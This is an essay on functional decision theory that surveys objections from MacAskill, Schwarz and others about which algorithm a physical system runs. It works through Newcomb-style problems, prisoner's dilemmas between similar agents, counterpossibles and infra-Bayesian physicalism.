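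If the minus sign on the foreign calculator means what ours does, the calculator works out the product and reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. But people there may write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, in which case the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks that nothing further about the calculators could settle the matter, so whether the two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret what they display.

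He then applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the boxes after simulating the person. FDT recommends taking one box if the simulation runs the person's own algorithm. But if whether it runs that algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read its symbols, FDT's recommendation depends on that choice too.

MacAskill allows that a good theory of implementation could answer his objection. He worries, however, that under almost all such theories, a physical process can run many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as a person's decision procedure. When she asks what would happen if her procedure gave a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy as well, and the difference in the economy could outweigh the thousand dollars she was thinking about.

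To estimate how likely such a coincidence is, suppose her procedure has ten yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. A process that responded yes or no at random would agree with her in every situation with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. If we may swap "yes" and "no" on any input or on the output, and pair her inputs with those of the process in any order, we get 2¹⁰ × 2 × 10!, or about 7.4 billion, attempts at a match, but the chance of finding one is still negligible. If we could label each whole situation however we liked, finding a match would be about as easy as it was with the rock. A condition like Chalmers's, which makes us label part by part, is therefore the main reason the economy doesn't count as running her procedure.

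It works less well for simple procedures. Once we build in her threshold, Ruth's rule is to do one thing if a number is above a certain level and another if it isn't. A fuse does the same with electric current. Thresholds are so common that a fuse can share the structure of Ruth's rule without any unlikely coincidence.

### Function, algorithm and code

MacAskill writes about algorithms, but defenders of FDT have pointed out that subjunctive dependence is officially about functions. Long multiplication and repeated addition are different algorithms for the same function. The steps of long multiplication written in English and their French translation express the same algorithm in different code.

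Switching from algorithms to functions doesn't by itself answer MacAskill's objection. His two calculators compute different functions from key presses to marks on a screen, however we read the minus sign, but whether they compute the same function from numbers to numbers depends on that reading. One defender of FDT chooses the function from key presses to marks, arguing that a calculator's properties can't depend on how people interpret it. But then a predictor who writes "1" in a notebook computes a different function from the woman who reaches out and takes one box, and FDT requires the two to be linked.

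Requiring the same code is even stricter, since it would exclude a predictor who works in another language. Requiring the same function is also too strict if the predictor is sometimes wrong. If she is right 99% of the time, her model and the person give different outputs in some situations, so they don't compute the same function. FDT therefore needs a looser relation than sameness, at whichever level we compare the two.

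### What one output reveals about another

The same defender suggests that the calculators share a sub-calculation. To display −56,088, the foreign calculator first has to multiply 123 by 456 to get 56,088, and then it adds the minus sign. A calculator that always showed one more than the right answer would also depend on this multiplication.

This is plausible for the calculator as we naturally picture it. But an engineer could build one that reverses the sign of 123 at the start and works with negative numbers throughout, so that 56,088 never appears inside it. It would display the same answer, but it's unclear what the two calculators would share inside. The reply also counts too much as sharing. Two strangers playing a prisoner's dilemma may both work out that 3 is more than 1, and then one cooperates out of kindness while the other defects out of spite. They share a sub-calculation,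 but we learn little from it about how their choices are connected.

In 2026 a contributor to Less Wrong proposed that two systems are relevantly the same if knowing the output of one helps someone work out the output of the other, a test that doesn't require looking inside either system. Knowing that the foreign calculator shows −56,088 saves us from doing the multiplication on ours, so the two pass. The contributor concedes that the test works only when the calculation is hard enough for a shortcut to be noticeable. Nobody needs another calculator's help to see what a calculator will show for 2 + 2. This limitation is supposed to be harmless for a person who is deliberating, because she doesn't yet know what she will choose. She assumes that her procedure gives "take one box", deduces what she can about the prediction, and does the same for "take both".

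The contributor gives an example of twins in a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and the other in a blue one. Their programs are written in two languages that differ only in that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. Suppose the red-room twin assumes that her procedure cooperates. If she exchanges "red" and "blue" throughout the full record of that calculation, she gets an equally valid record of the procedure cooperating in the blue room. She can also prove that translating a program from one language into the other never changes its behaviour. So she can deduce that her twin cooperates if she does, and by similar reasoning that he defects if she defects.

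Relabelling doesn't disturb inferences like this. Anyone who knows how the calculators are built can infer one display from the other, whatever the minus sign means. In Newcomb's problem, too, the simulation's output determines whether the predictor puts a million dollars in the box, which isn't a matter of notation. The test also excludes the fuse, since the current has nothing to do with the forecast and learning that Ruth took her umbrella doesn't help us predict whether the fuse will blow. It excludes Putnam's rock as well, because we can't label a minute of the rock's morning "takes the umbrella" without already knowing what Ruth decided.

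The smoking lesion problem is a harder case for the test. Knowing that someone smokes helps us work out whether she has the lesion, but FDT is supposed to ignore that link. So the test has to count only what follows by calculation, not what we learn from statistics. The contributor intends this restriction, but it isn't easy to apply to people, because nearly everything we know about how others decide comes from observing them.

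People who are only partly alike raise another difficulty. Suppose Ruth and Ines are each still working out the chance of rain from the same long table of measurements. Ruth will take an umbrella if the chance is above 0.3, and Ines if it is above 0.5. If Ruth's result is to leave hers, the chance is at most 0.3, so Ines will leave hers too. If Ruth's result is to take hers, Ines might do either, because the chance could lie between the two thresholds. To weigh her options, Ruth would need to know how likely each result is before the calculation is finished, which requires a theory of logical uncertainty. Deciding whether the two women are "relevantly the same" wouldn't give her those probabilities.

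A 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, presses MacAskill's points and adds a puzzle about a twin who is psychologically identical to the chooser until the moment of choice, and who then defects. If he defects, the essay argues, FDT tells her to defect too. But then the two have run the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they have run different algorithms, so she should defect. This circle arises only if we compare the two final choices to decide whether the algorithms are the same. Under the inference test, we ask instead whether her output can be deduced from his. If both of them are deterministic and face the same inputs, it can, so she will defect too. If chance or some small difference between their brains can make their choices differ at the last moment, it can't. The inference test avoids the circle, but it requires us to accept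 that two people with identical psychology might still not be running the same procedure in the sense that matters.

Encryption shows that the test's result also depends on who applies it. Stoica describes a method that lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting them, so that only the data's owner can decode the answer. If Ruth's decision procedure ran on such a server, only someone with the key could learn her choice from the output. By the inference test, the server would therefore be running her procedure relative to someone who has the key, but not relative to anyone else. A decision theorist may be able to accept this, since expected utility already depends on what a person believes. But accepting it means giving up the idea that the facts about where a program is running are the same for everyone.

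### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy, working with Alexander Appel, has tried to define mathematically which computations a universe runs. Their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, starts from a joint hypothesis about what programs output and what the physical world is like, rather than by matching physical states to computational ones. Roughly, a program is running if the world would look different if the program's output were different.

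The simplest case has one program, which outputs either 0 or 1. Suppose our hypothesis is that a lamp is on with probability 0.1 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.8 if the output is 1:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.3, which is the overlap between the two distributions, or the part of the lamp's behaviour that could be the same whatever the program outputs. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, this is the highest probability we can give to the program not running, so the program runs with probability at least 0.7. If the two rows were identical, the overlap would be 1 and we would have no reason to think the program was running. The general operation, called the bridge transform, does the same for many programs at once. It sets only a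 lower limit on the probability that a program is running, because a more detailed look at the world could always reveal some small feature that depends on a program we had thought was idle.

Both of MacAskill's calculators would display something different if 123 × 456 came to something else, so both run the multiplication, and nobody has to interpret the minus sign. Putnam's rock would be just as warm whatever Ruth's procedure told her to do, so on any sensible hypothesis the rock gives us no reason to think that it runs her procedure.

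The theory requires us to be uncertain about the outputs of programs, even ones as easy as 2 + 2. If a hypothesis includes the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, the theory counts that fact as present everywhere in the physical world. Ordinary probabilities are not enough either, because they make nearly every program count as always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use sets of probability distributions and judge a policy by the worst result in the set. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory's name refers to this method.

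The published version of the theory covers only a finite list of programs, a finite set of physical states and a limited stretch of time. The theory also implies that, for an agent, running more computations can never make things worse, so the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome. Kosoy regards this conflict with ordinary human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory, and says that every solution she knows requires accepting something strange.

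Two other assumptions matter more for telling whether two people run the same program. First, the hypothesis must specify in advance how the physical world depends on each program's output, so people with different hypotheses may disagree about what is running. Kosoy and Appel suggest that rational agents might come to agree, but they leave this for future work. Second, the agent's own program must be on the list from the start. A software designer can supply it by copying the code. For Ruth, someone would first have to decide which program is hers, and the theory provides no method for this.

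## Does it matter for a decision which program a person is said to run?

Replying to Hanson in the discussion under Hanson's post, Yudkowsky thought nobody needs a way to find the one correct division of a person into program and data. An engineer can describe a pocket calculator in a dozen ways at once without difficulty, and on his view a person can do the same with herself. Whether he was right depends on exactly what she supposes when she weighs an option, which is stated most clearly in the formula he and Soares published eight years later.

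### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write functional decision theory (FDT) roughly like this:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the *a* in *A* that maximises E(*V* | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *A* is the set of actions open to the person, and *a* is one of them.
- *x* is everything she has observed.
- *P* is her probability distribution, which records how likely she thinks each thing is.
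- *G* is a graph, a set of arrows showing what depends on what.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E(*V* | …) is its average, given whatever comes after the upright line.
- "do" marks a supposed change, as it did in the probabilities for causal decision theory, and the effects of the change now pass along the arrows of *G*.
- The expression in quotation marks is a variable in her picture of the world. It stands for the output of her own decision procedure, given these beliefs and observations.

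To use the formula, she supposes that her procedure outputs a particular action, follows the arrows to find what else would then be different, and works out the average utility. She does this for every action and chooses the one with the highest average.

The formula for causal decision theory (CDT) looks much the same:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the *a* in *A* that maximises E(*V* | do(act = *a*), observations = *x*)

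A follower of CDT supposes changes to her physical act, not to the output of her procedure. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from the act to the prediction, so the chance that box B is full stays the same whatever she supposes. In the FDT graph, arrows lead from the output to both the act and the prediction, so the box is 99% likely to be full when a follower of FDT supposes "take one box" and 1% likely when she supposes "take both". A follower of CDT uses an observation *x* to update her probabilities, while a follower of FDT uses it to pick out which output she is supposing, the one her procedure gives on *x*.

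Yudkowsky and Soares say it is harmless for a formula to contain its own name, even if this looks circular, because a person can have a name for a quantity without knowing its value. Another theorem of Kleene's shows how to write a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

### Subjunctive dependence

FDT needs *G* to include more than ordinary causal arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. In the abstract of their paper's 2020 journal version, Soares and Levinstein describe this as results being identical for logical rather than causal reasons.

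If a scribe writes down what a calculator in Paris shows for 6288 + 1048, her note depends causally on the display. It also depends subjunctively on the display, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A calculator on the far side of the universe, owned by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves, would also show 7336 if it added the same numbers, although neither machine has affected the other and they may share no relevant history. But if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

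The match may be imperfect, because a cosmic ray might disrupt one of the calculators or a predictor's model of a person might be slightly wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this weakens the link without eliminating it, but they don't say how to measure a weakened link. Most of the problems in this section arise from that omission.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson

In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote his theory as an instruction to pick the action with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities that hold if "this computation" yields that action. Hanson took "this computation" to mean the program that a person's body runs, and asked which of the many possible programs it was. Yudkowsky answered that the phrase refers only to that one equation, not to a whole brain. Which action maximises the formula is a mathematical fact, like the product of 123 and 456, and the person doesn't know it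 until she has finished deliberating. She supposes that the answer is one particular action, revises her beliefs about the world to match, and then does the same for each alternative.

He illustrated this with a calculator. Someone who knows its circuit diagram types in 3 + 3, and "6" appears. She can take this as showing that 3 + 3 = 6, that this type of circuit gives a certain output, that 3 + 3 is an even number, or that 2 × 3 = 6. Each interpretation may at first suggest something different about what another, similar calculator will show, but if she reasons soundly, her conclusions will all be compatible. If describing the calculator in two ways led her to a contradiction, she would have made a mistake in her logic.

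Yudkowsky therefore regarded talk of "all computations similar to yourself" as a loose summary. A person can reason from one mathematical fact to another without listing everyone who runs her program and assuming that they all choose alike. Mathematicians reasoned this way when they showed that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from the Taniyama conjecture, which nobody had yet proved.

Kleene's s-m-n theorem supports him here, although it seemed to strengthen Hanson's objection. Ruth, who is deciding whether to take her umbrella, might describe herself as a program that receives a threshold and a forecast, or as one that has her threshold built in and receives only the forecast. By the theorem, the two programs always give the same result when the first receives her threshold. So if she supposes that one outputs "take it", she can deduce that the other does too, provided she holds the theorem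 fixed under that supposition. Anything that follows about Omar or Ines from one description then follows from the other.

But the reply assumes that the person chooses by working out the equation, and no human being does. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know whether someone who only approximates the equation should suppose something about its true maximum or about the result of her own rough method. He called this an open problem. Since every living person is in the position of approximating the equation, part of Hanson's question returns.

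### A dilemma between neighbours

Yudkowsky then asked for a specific case where it matters which computation a person thinks she is, given that she can use any mathematical reasoning she likes. Another participant suggested a prisoner's dilemma between two players who aren't running exactly the same program on the same data. Should one of them view herself as controlling both choices, or only her own?

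Suppose the players are Ruth and her neighbour Ines, with the same payoffs as in the dilemma with a copy: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for a lone cooperator. Let *q* be the probability that their choices are tied, so that Ines does whatever Ruth does. If their choices aren't tied, Ines cooperates with probability *c*, whatever Ruth does. Ruth's expected utilities are:

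- if she cooperates: 3*q* + (1 − *q*) × 3*c*
- if she defects: *q* + (1 − *q*)(5*c* + 1 − *c*), which is *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 + 4*c*)

Cooperating is better when 2*q* is greater than (1 − *q*)(1 + *c*). Rearranged, that gives:

*q* > (1 + *c*)/(3 + *c*)

The threshold rises from 1/3 if Ines would never cooperate of her own accord (*c* = 0) to 1/2 if she certainly would (*c* = 1). So Ruth should cooperate whenever *q* is above 1/2 and defect whenever it is below 1/3, and she only has to think about *c* when *q* is in between. When *c* is 1/2, the threshold is 3/7, or about 43%. This is consistent with the 71% chance of choosing alike required for cooperating with an imperfect copy, because players whose choices aren't tied will still match half the time by luck: 3/7 + (4/7 × 1/2) = 5/7, or about 71%.

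Hanson's divisions correspond to extreme values of *q*. Suppose Ruth defines her program broadly, so that it contains only what she and Ines have in common, and chooses as though she were settling its output for both of them. She has in effect set *q* to 1, and she cooperates because 3 is more than 1. If she instead defines it so narrowly that it includes every detail in which they differ, Ines doesn't run it. Ruth then treats *q* as 0, and defecting beats cooperating by 1 + *c*.

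Different ways of dividing program from data do lead to different choices, as Hanson said. But neither figure is believable for two neighbours who are alike in some ways and not in others. A program can give different results on different data, so even if Ines runs Ruth's broadly defined program, she may not choose as Ruth does. Two people can also run different programs without their choices being independent. If Ruth knew *q* and *c*, she could make her decision without dividing program from data.

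Yudkowsky replied that finding *q* is not a special problem for his theory. An onlooker who knows something about how Ruth and Ines think, and who hears that Ruth's procedure has output "cooperate", also has to decide what to infer about Ines, even though he isn't playing the game. The participant who had suggested the example agreed that with a general theory of logical uncertainty, nobody would need an answer to Hanson's question, but neither of them had such a theory.

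The argument is now about *q*, the amount by which supposing that Ruth cooperates, rather than defects, raises the probability that Ines cooperates. If Ines tended to do the opposite of Ruth, like MacAskill's calculator with its reversed minus signs, *q* would be negative. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from a similar question about how a person's own decision should affect what she believes about others who resemble her, and treats evidential, causal and functional decision theory as rival answers. A causal decision theorist sets *q* to 0, because nothing Ruth does in her room affects Ines, but everyone else has to explain where their value of *q* comes from.

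### Taking the number from evidence

In evidential decision theory (EDT), *q* is a statistical quantity. Suppose Ruth finds the records of many earlier games between neighbours. When one player cooperated, the other cooperated 80% of the time, and when one defected, the other cooperated 30% of the time, so *q* is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Cooperating is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to her, and defecting is worth 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so she cooperates.

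But perhaps the records reflect only that some streets are friendly and others aren't. In that case, Ruth's defecting won't make her street less friendly. Followers of FDT want to ignore such links, as they ignore the link between smoking and the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares give a simpler example of how evidence can mislead someone about her options. A woman can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. It doesn't follow that she should take the $1.

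The 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that FDT cannot take its probabilities from evidence without becoming a kind of evidential decision theory (EDT). Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and a predictor checks only for the gene. Someone who learns that her procedure takes one box has evidence that she probably lacks the gene and that the money is probably there. If FDT used that probability, it would recommend taking one box. But her choice has no effect on the gene, and FDT is supposed to ignore such links.

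Since a gene isn't an algorithm, we could try counting only what her output reveals about the outputs of *other algorithms*. The essay responds by changing the smoking case slightly. The lesion is now harmless, but an algorithm checks whether a person has it and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more inclined to smoke. Smoking is then evidence about an algorithm's output, so under the new rule she abstains. That seems as misguided as abstaining because of the original lesion. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that the mere presence of an algorithm somewhere in the causal chain can't be what matters.

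### Supposing something impossible

Yudkowsky and Soares want *q* to come from the graph. Ruth supposes that her decision function gives a certain output, then follows the arrows to Ines. But if the function yields "defect", supposing that it yields "cooperate" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 doesn't equal 7336. A conditional with an impossible "if" part is called a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is the lack of a good account of counterpossibles.

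In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which that sum has a different answer. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, that world would have radically different laws and perhaps no atoms, so imagining it doesn't help someone choose between boxes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares FDT's suppositions with proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime number accepts whatever follows, including absurdities. If Ruth reasoned like that from a false supposition about her own output, she could conclude both that Ines cooperates and that Ines defects.

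Schwarz also worries that Ruth's probabilities may be incoherent while she is supposing. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which may logically rule out what she is supposing. If it does, her probabilities break the ordinary rules, under which a person can't be certain of some claims and doubt what they entail. He also asks whether we can change what FDT outputs in this dilemma while keeping its output in every other problem fixed. If we can't, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a quite different act in a different problem.

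Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either that claim or its opposite is probably a contradiction. The conjecture is a better comparison than the largest prime because it is still unsettled, like Ruth's choice. But the comparison justifies her in supposing each output only while she is undecided, and it doesn't give her a value for *q*.

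Schwarz suggests avoiding impossible suppositions altogether. Ruth could suppose "I am the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem", which is not contradictory because such agents are possible. Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "Ruth's decision algorithm" may mean the particular function that in fact describes her, or it may mean whichever function describes her, as "the tallest person in the room" means whoever is tallest. On the second reading, the algorithm could easily have given a different output, since Ruth could have had a different algorithm. Only the first reading leads to counterpossibles, and Kocurek argues that it matters only for an agent who is certain which function she runs. People rarely are, because they can't observe their own decision-making directly. He allows for exceptions, such as someone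 who has had years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced by a theory that she is sure she follows it.

This is an attractive account of human deliberation, and it makes Hanson's question less pressing, because Ruth no longer has to identify her program before supposing anything about it. Kocurek thinks this reading is arguably enough for FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. But the two readings can give different values of *q*. Suppose someone scanned Ruth yesterday and built a copy of her from the scan. If Ruth had been a different kind of person, the copy would have been different too, so *q* is close to 1 on either reading. Then suppose a creature on the far side of the universe happens to reason exactly as she does. If *Ruth* had been a different kind of person, the creature would have been just the same, so *q* is 0. If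 *the function* had given a different output, both of them would have chosen differently, so *q* is 1. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want *q* to be 1, since they were careful to say that aliens could share a function with us without any common cause.

Schwarz has an example in which this difference changes the advice. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them, and he is miserable. Schwarz reasonably finds this result strange. If the man supposes only that *he* is the kind of person who has no children, his father's decision stays the same (at least if the man didn't simply inherit his way of deciding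 from him), and he can remain childless. FDT gives its unwelcome answer because it uses a broader supposition about everyone who follows the theory, including his father.

Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, believes that the remaining counterpossibles are manageable too. Some philosophers handle them by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones and ranking them all by similarity to ours, and others put mathematical facts into graphs alongside causes. Kocurek himself treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the person means by her words. On this view, a person who supposes a contradiction is using "not" in an unusual way. We can describe her beliefs with our ordinary "not", so her probabilities still obey the usual rules. This deals with Schwarz's worry about probabilities fairly well. But Kocurek admits that context has to settle which changes of meaning are reasonable.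 His approach also doesn't determine what Ruth's supposition implies about Ines.

### Working out what follows

The participants in the 2009 discussion hoped to get the number from a theory of logical uncertainty. Ruth and Ines's unfinished rain calculation shows how this might work. Suppose each woman cooperates in the dilemma if the result is above her threshold, still 0.3 for Ruth and 0.5 for Ines. An onlooker knows both rules but not the result, and considers every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

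If he supposes that Ruth cooperates, the number is between 0.3 and 1, and Ines cooperates too for five-sevenths of that range. If he supposes that Ruth defects, the number is at most 0.3 and Ines certainly defects. So *q* is 5/7 and *c* is 0. With these figures, cooperating is worth about 2.1 to Ruth and defecting is worth 1. But if Ines's threshold were 0.9, she would cooperate for only a seventh of the range. Cooperating would then be worth about 0.4 to Ruth, so she should defect.

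Dividing the person into program and data doesn't settle whether Ruth should cooperate. She and Ines run the same program in both versions of the case if the thresholds are data, and different programs in both if the thresholds are built in. Yet Ruth should cooperate in one version and defect in the other, and the onlooker can see why without deciding what her program is.

Real life is harder, of course. The onlooker knew both rules exactly, and he simply assumed that all the results were equally likely. Ordinary probability theory doesn't really allow even that much, because it requires him to be certain of everything that follows from what he knows, including the result of the calculation. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, discusses the problem in a long comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He points to logical induction, which generalises probability theory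 to uncertainty about logical facts while keeping many of the virtues of ordinary probabilities. But he says that so far it has produced only something closer in spirit to EDT, which agrees with FDT in some problems and not in others. (He also mentions a simplified model in which an agent treats an option as possible on the basis of what it can and can't prove. The agent then has well-defined alternatives to compare, even though it will in fact take only one of them.)

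Yudkowsky had noticed a related difficulty in 2009. If Ruth *observed* that a perfect copy of her had cooperated, she could infer that cooperating has the higher expected utility, because her procedure always picks the better option. But when she *supposes* that her procedure cooperates, she mustn't draw that conclusion, or each option would look best as soon as she considered it. The supposition has to change her beliefs about Ines without changing her beliefs about which option is better. Yudkowsky suggested either separating the physical conclusions from the logical ones, or ordering logical facts so that the comparison of utilities comes before the output and changing the output can't affect the comparison. He didn't work out either suggestion in detail.

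The 2026 essay is much more pessimistic. Its author can make sense of a probability that a similar but not identical twin cooperates if he does. But FDT can't use that probability, because it includes links like the one with the gene. He argues that FDT needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are that doesn't rely on statistics, and that there is no single privileged way to construct one. In a footnote, he makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs always match. In every other case, including a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor doesn't simulate the person exactly, he thinks FDT gives no answer.

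This goes too far as a claim of principle. The onlooker got his figure of 5/7 from two rules and a shared calculation, without consulting records of how Ruth and Ines had behaved. But the figure depended on how likely he thought each result was, so it isn't the "privileged" measure that the essay requires. In practice, nobody knows her neighbour's rules in nearly this much detail, so Ruth would have to rely on what she has seen Ines do.

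### Scots, lesions and sharp jumps

MacAskill argues that most predictors wouldn't need anything resembling a person's algorithm. A predictor might know only whether the person is Scottish, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. Or it might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave it behind. These links look like mere correlations, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacAskill objects that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works, so FDT loses much of its motivation.

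Demski has some sympathy with this, and says that FDT takes both boxes more often than its supporters would like. But he doubts that anyone should take one box in every such case, and he suggests how the link could be partly logical. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale, and the tale is connected with why a certain Scotswoman takes both boxes. If we suppose that she takes one box instead, we should perhaps suppose that the others who read the tale do too. This would change the Scottish average a little, though maybe not enough to change the prediction.

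Even a weak link could matter, because the two prizes differ so much in size. If *q* now stands for how much supposing "one box" raises the probability that box B is full, taking one box is better when *q* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, or when *q* is above 0.001. Demski's Scotswoman should therefore take one box if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the fairy-tale readers would change the prediction, but nobody knows how to estimate that probability.

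MacAskill's other argument concerns cases that lie between a predictor and a lesion. In his example, a physical process S tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in box B. If S does both directly, FDT treats it like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes. If instead an agent looks at S, sees that it will make someone take one box, and puts the money in for that reason, FDT's supporters would presumably say that the person choosing should take one box. But the agent could be very simple and only half understand what it is doing, or we could leave the agent out and make S gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. MacAskill argues that at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible.

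Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has switches like this. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change in their values can reverse the advice. This is a good answer if *q* rises gradually as S becomes more like a predictor. The advice then changes at *q* = 0.001, where the two options are worth the same, and someone who misjudges *q* slightly loses almost nothing. But if a process either runs a person's algorithm or doesn't, *q* jumps from 0 to nearly 1 at some point along the series, and the advantage of taking one box jumps by almost a million dollars. MacAskill is right to find that jump implausible. FDT can avoid his objection only if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggested when they wrote of weakened links.

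### Who draws the graph?

Even if dependence is a matter of degree, something has to determine it. The formula takes the graph *G* of these dependences as given, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding this graph is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. MacAskill concludes that FDT is less a theory than "a promissory note".

Its defenders answer that other theories also start from things they don't explain. In 2009 one participant suggested treating the division into program and data as something a person brings to the theory, as she brings her probabilities and utilities to EDT and her beliefs about causes to CDT. Demski says much the same about *G*, since CDT needs a graph too and nobody expects the theory to produce it. He also thinks the arrows for logical dependence, like probabilities, may be partly subjective, and so part of how a person sees the problem rather than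 a fact she has to discover. The same goes for some versions of CDT without graphs. In Lewis's version, a person considers the closest possible world in which she acts differently, and it isn't obvious that there is a single fact about which world is closest.

This is partly true, but it can also be an excuse. Another participant in the 2009 discussion said that the word "prior", meaning a person's starting probabilities, is a get-out-of-jail card, because anyone can use it to stop investigating. If game theorists had been content to say "choose the best reply to whatever you believe about your opponent", they might never have discovered Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Demski himself admits that a theory is worse if it leaves more open.

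A graph of logical dependence also seems harder to find than a causal graph. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Judea Pearl, whose methods they borrow, has explained how to discover causes from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done this for logical dependence. Demski isn't sure the gap is so wide. He suggests that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might more easily come to believe that it controls the simulation than work out that the two are on separate computers. That is plausible for exact copies, which agree every time, but it is less encouraging for Ruth and Ines. Nobody can make a function give a different output and see what else changes, the way a doctor can give half of her patients a drug and see who recovers. Ruth could try the same hundred problems on herself and on Ines and count how often they agree, but she would still have to judge how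 much of the agreement comes from thinking alike and how much from living on the same street.

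## Can someone choose as if controlling all physical processes?

If the laws of physics count as Ruth's program, as in Hanson's first extreme case, the logical decision theories might have her decide what Ines, the kettle and the weather do, as well as what she does herself. Nobody recommends this, but the theories would have a serious fault if they implied it. Whether they do depends on whether she is supposed to settle only what the program does with her own data or what it does with any data.

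### What the laws do with Ruth

Dai's algorithm looks for every place where the world runs the program S on the input X. Let S be the laws of physics, treated as a rule that takes a thing's complete physical state and gives its state a moment later. X is then Ruth's exact physical state as she stands by the door (strictly, X would have to include her surroundings too), and the output Y is her state a moment later.

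On this division, S runs everywhere, but hardly ever on X. The kettle is in a different state from Ruth, so the laws have a different input there. If Ruth settles only what S returns on X, she settles what happens to her own body and to any exact physical duplicate of it, but not what the kettle does.

Hanson's other extreme, which treats each physical state as its own program with no data, picks out exactly the same things. Kleene's s-m-n theorem lets us build X into S, and only Ruth and her exact duplicates run the resulting program. So if she settles a single output, the two divisions give the same advice, even though one seemed to give her control over everything and the other over almost nothing.

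In a toy universe, fixing a law's output for one state can leave its outputs for the others open. Suppose every object is always in one of four states, and a law specifies which state follows each. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible laws. If we fix only what follows Ruth's state, 4³ = 64 of them remain. If the kettle is in a different state from Ruth, its next state could still be any of the four.

Real laws, however, are general rules, not lists like this. If Ruth explained a different result for her own body by imagining a change in the strength of electrical attraction, the kettle would behave differently too. Dai counts logical links of this kind as consequences of a choice. One of his examples is a program other than S that gives the same output as S on some inputs. Ruth therefore has to suppose a different output without explaining it by a change in the laws.

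### Choosing the whole table

In some versions of the logical theories, the agent chooses a whole policy. One commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagined that the agent's creator had unlimited time to write a lookup table with the best output for every input the agent might receive. Given input X, the agent returns the output listed for X. For Ruth's umbrella rule, the table has a line for each possible forecast, and each line gives an action she could take on some morning.

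If S is the laws of physics, the table has a line for every possible physical state, including those of kettles, clouds and tides. Choosing the best table would mean choosing the laws of physics, and so choosing for every object. Ruth can't do this, even if she would prefer laws under which it rains only at night, because an option is something a person can settle by deciding, and her deciding takes place in her brain under the laws that already hold.

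Dai asks what S should be, which makes sense for someone about to write a program, but nobody is about to write the laws of physics. In his picture, the laws belong to a larger program P, which describes the whole universe and runs S as a subroutine. S is the part that compares possible outputs and picks the one it prefers. The laws also govern a kettle heating up, and nothing is compared there. When Ruth weighs the nuisance of an umbrella against the chance of rain, that comparison depends on the particular arrangement of matter in her head as well as on the laws. The laws alone are therefore a program in Hanson's sense but not a decision procedure, because they don't turn anyone's beliefs and aims into a choice.

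This answers the extreme case fairly well. It doesn't help much with intermediate divisions between program and data, since many of them leave the weighing of options inside the program.

### Supposing an output without changing physics

In a short aside in his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky said that a person should infer nothing about physics from supposing a particular output, as long as every option is compatible with physics as far as she can work out. Ruth can't calculate from the laws of physics whether she will take her umbrella, so she can suppose either choice without changing her beliefs about those laws.

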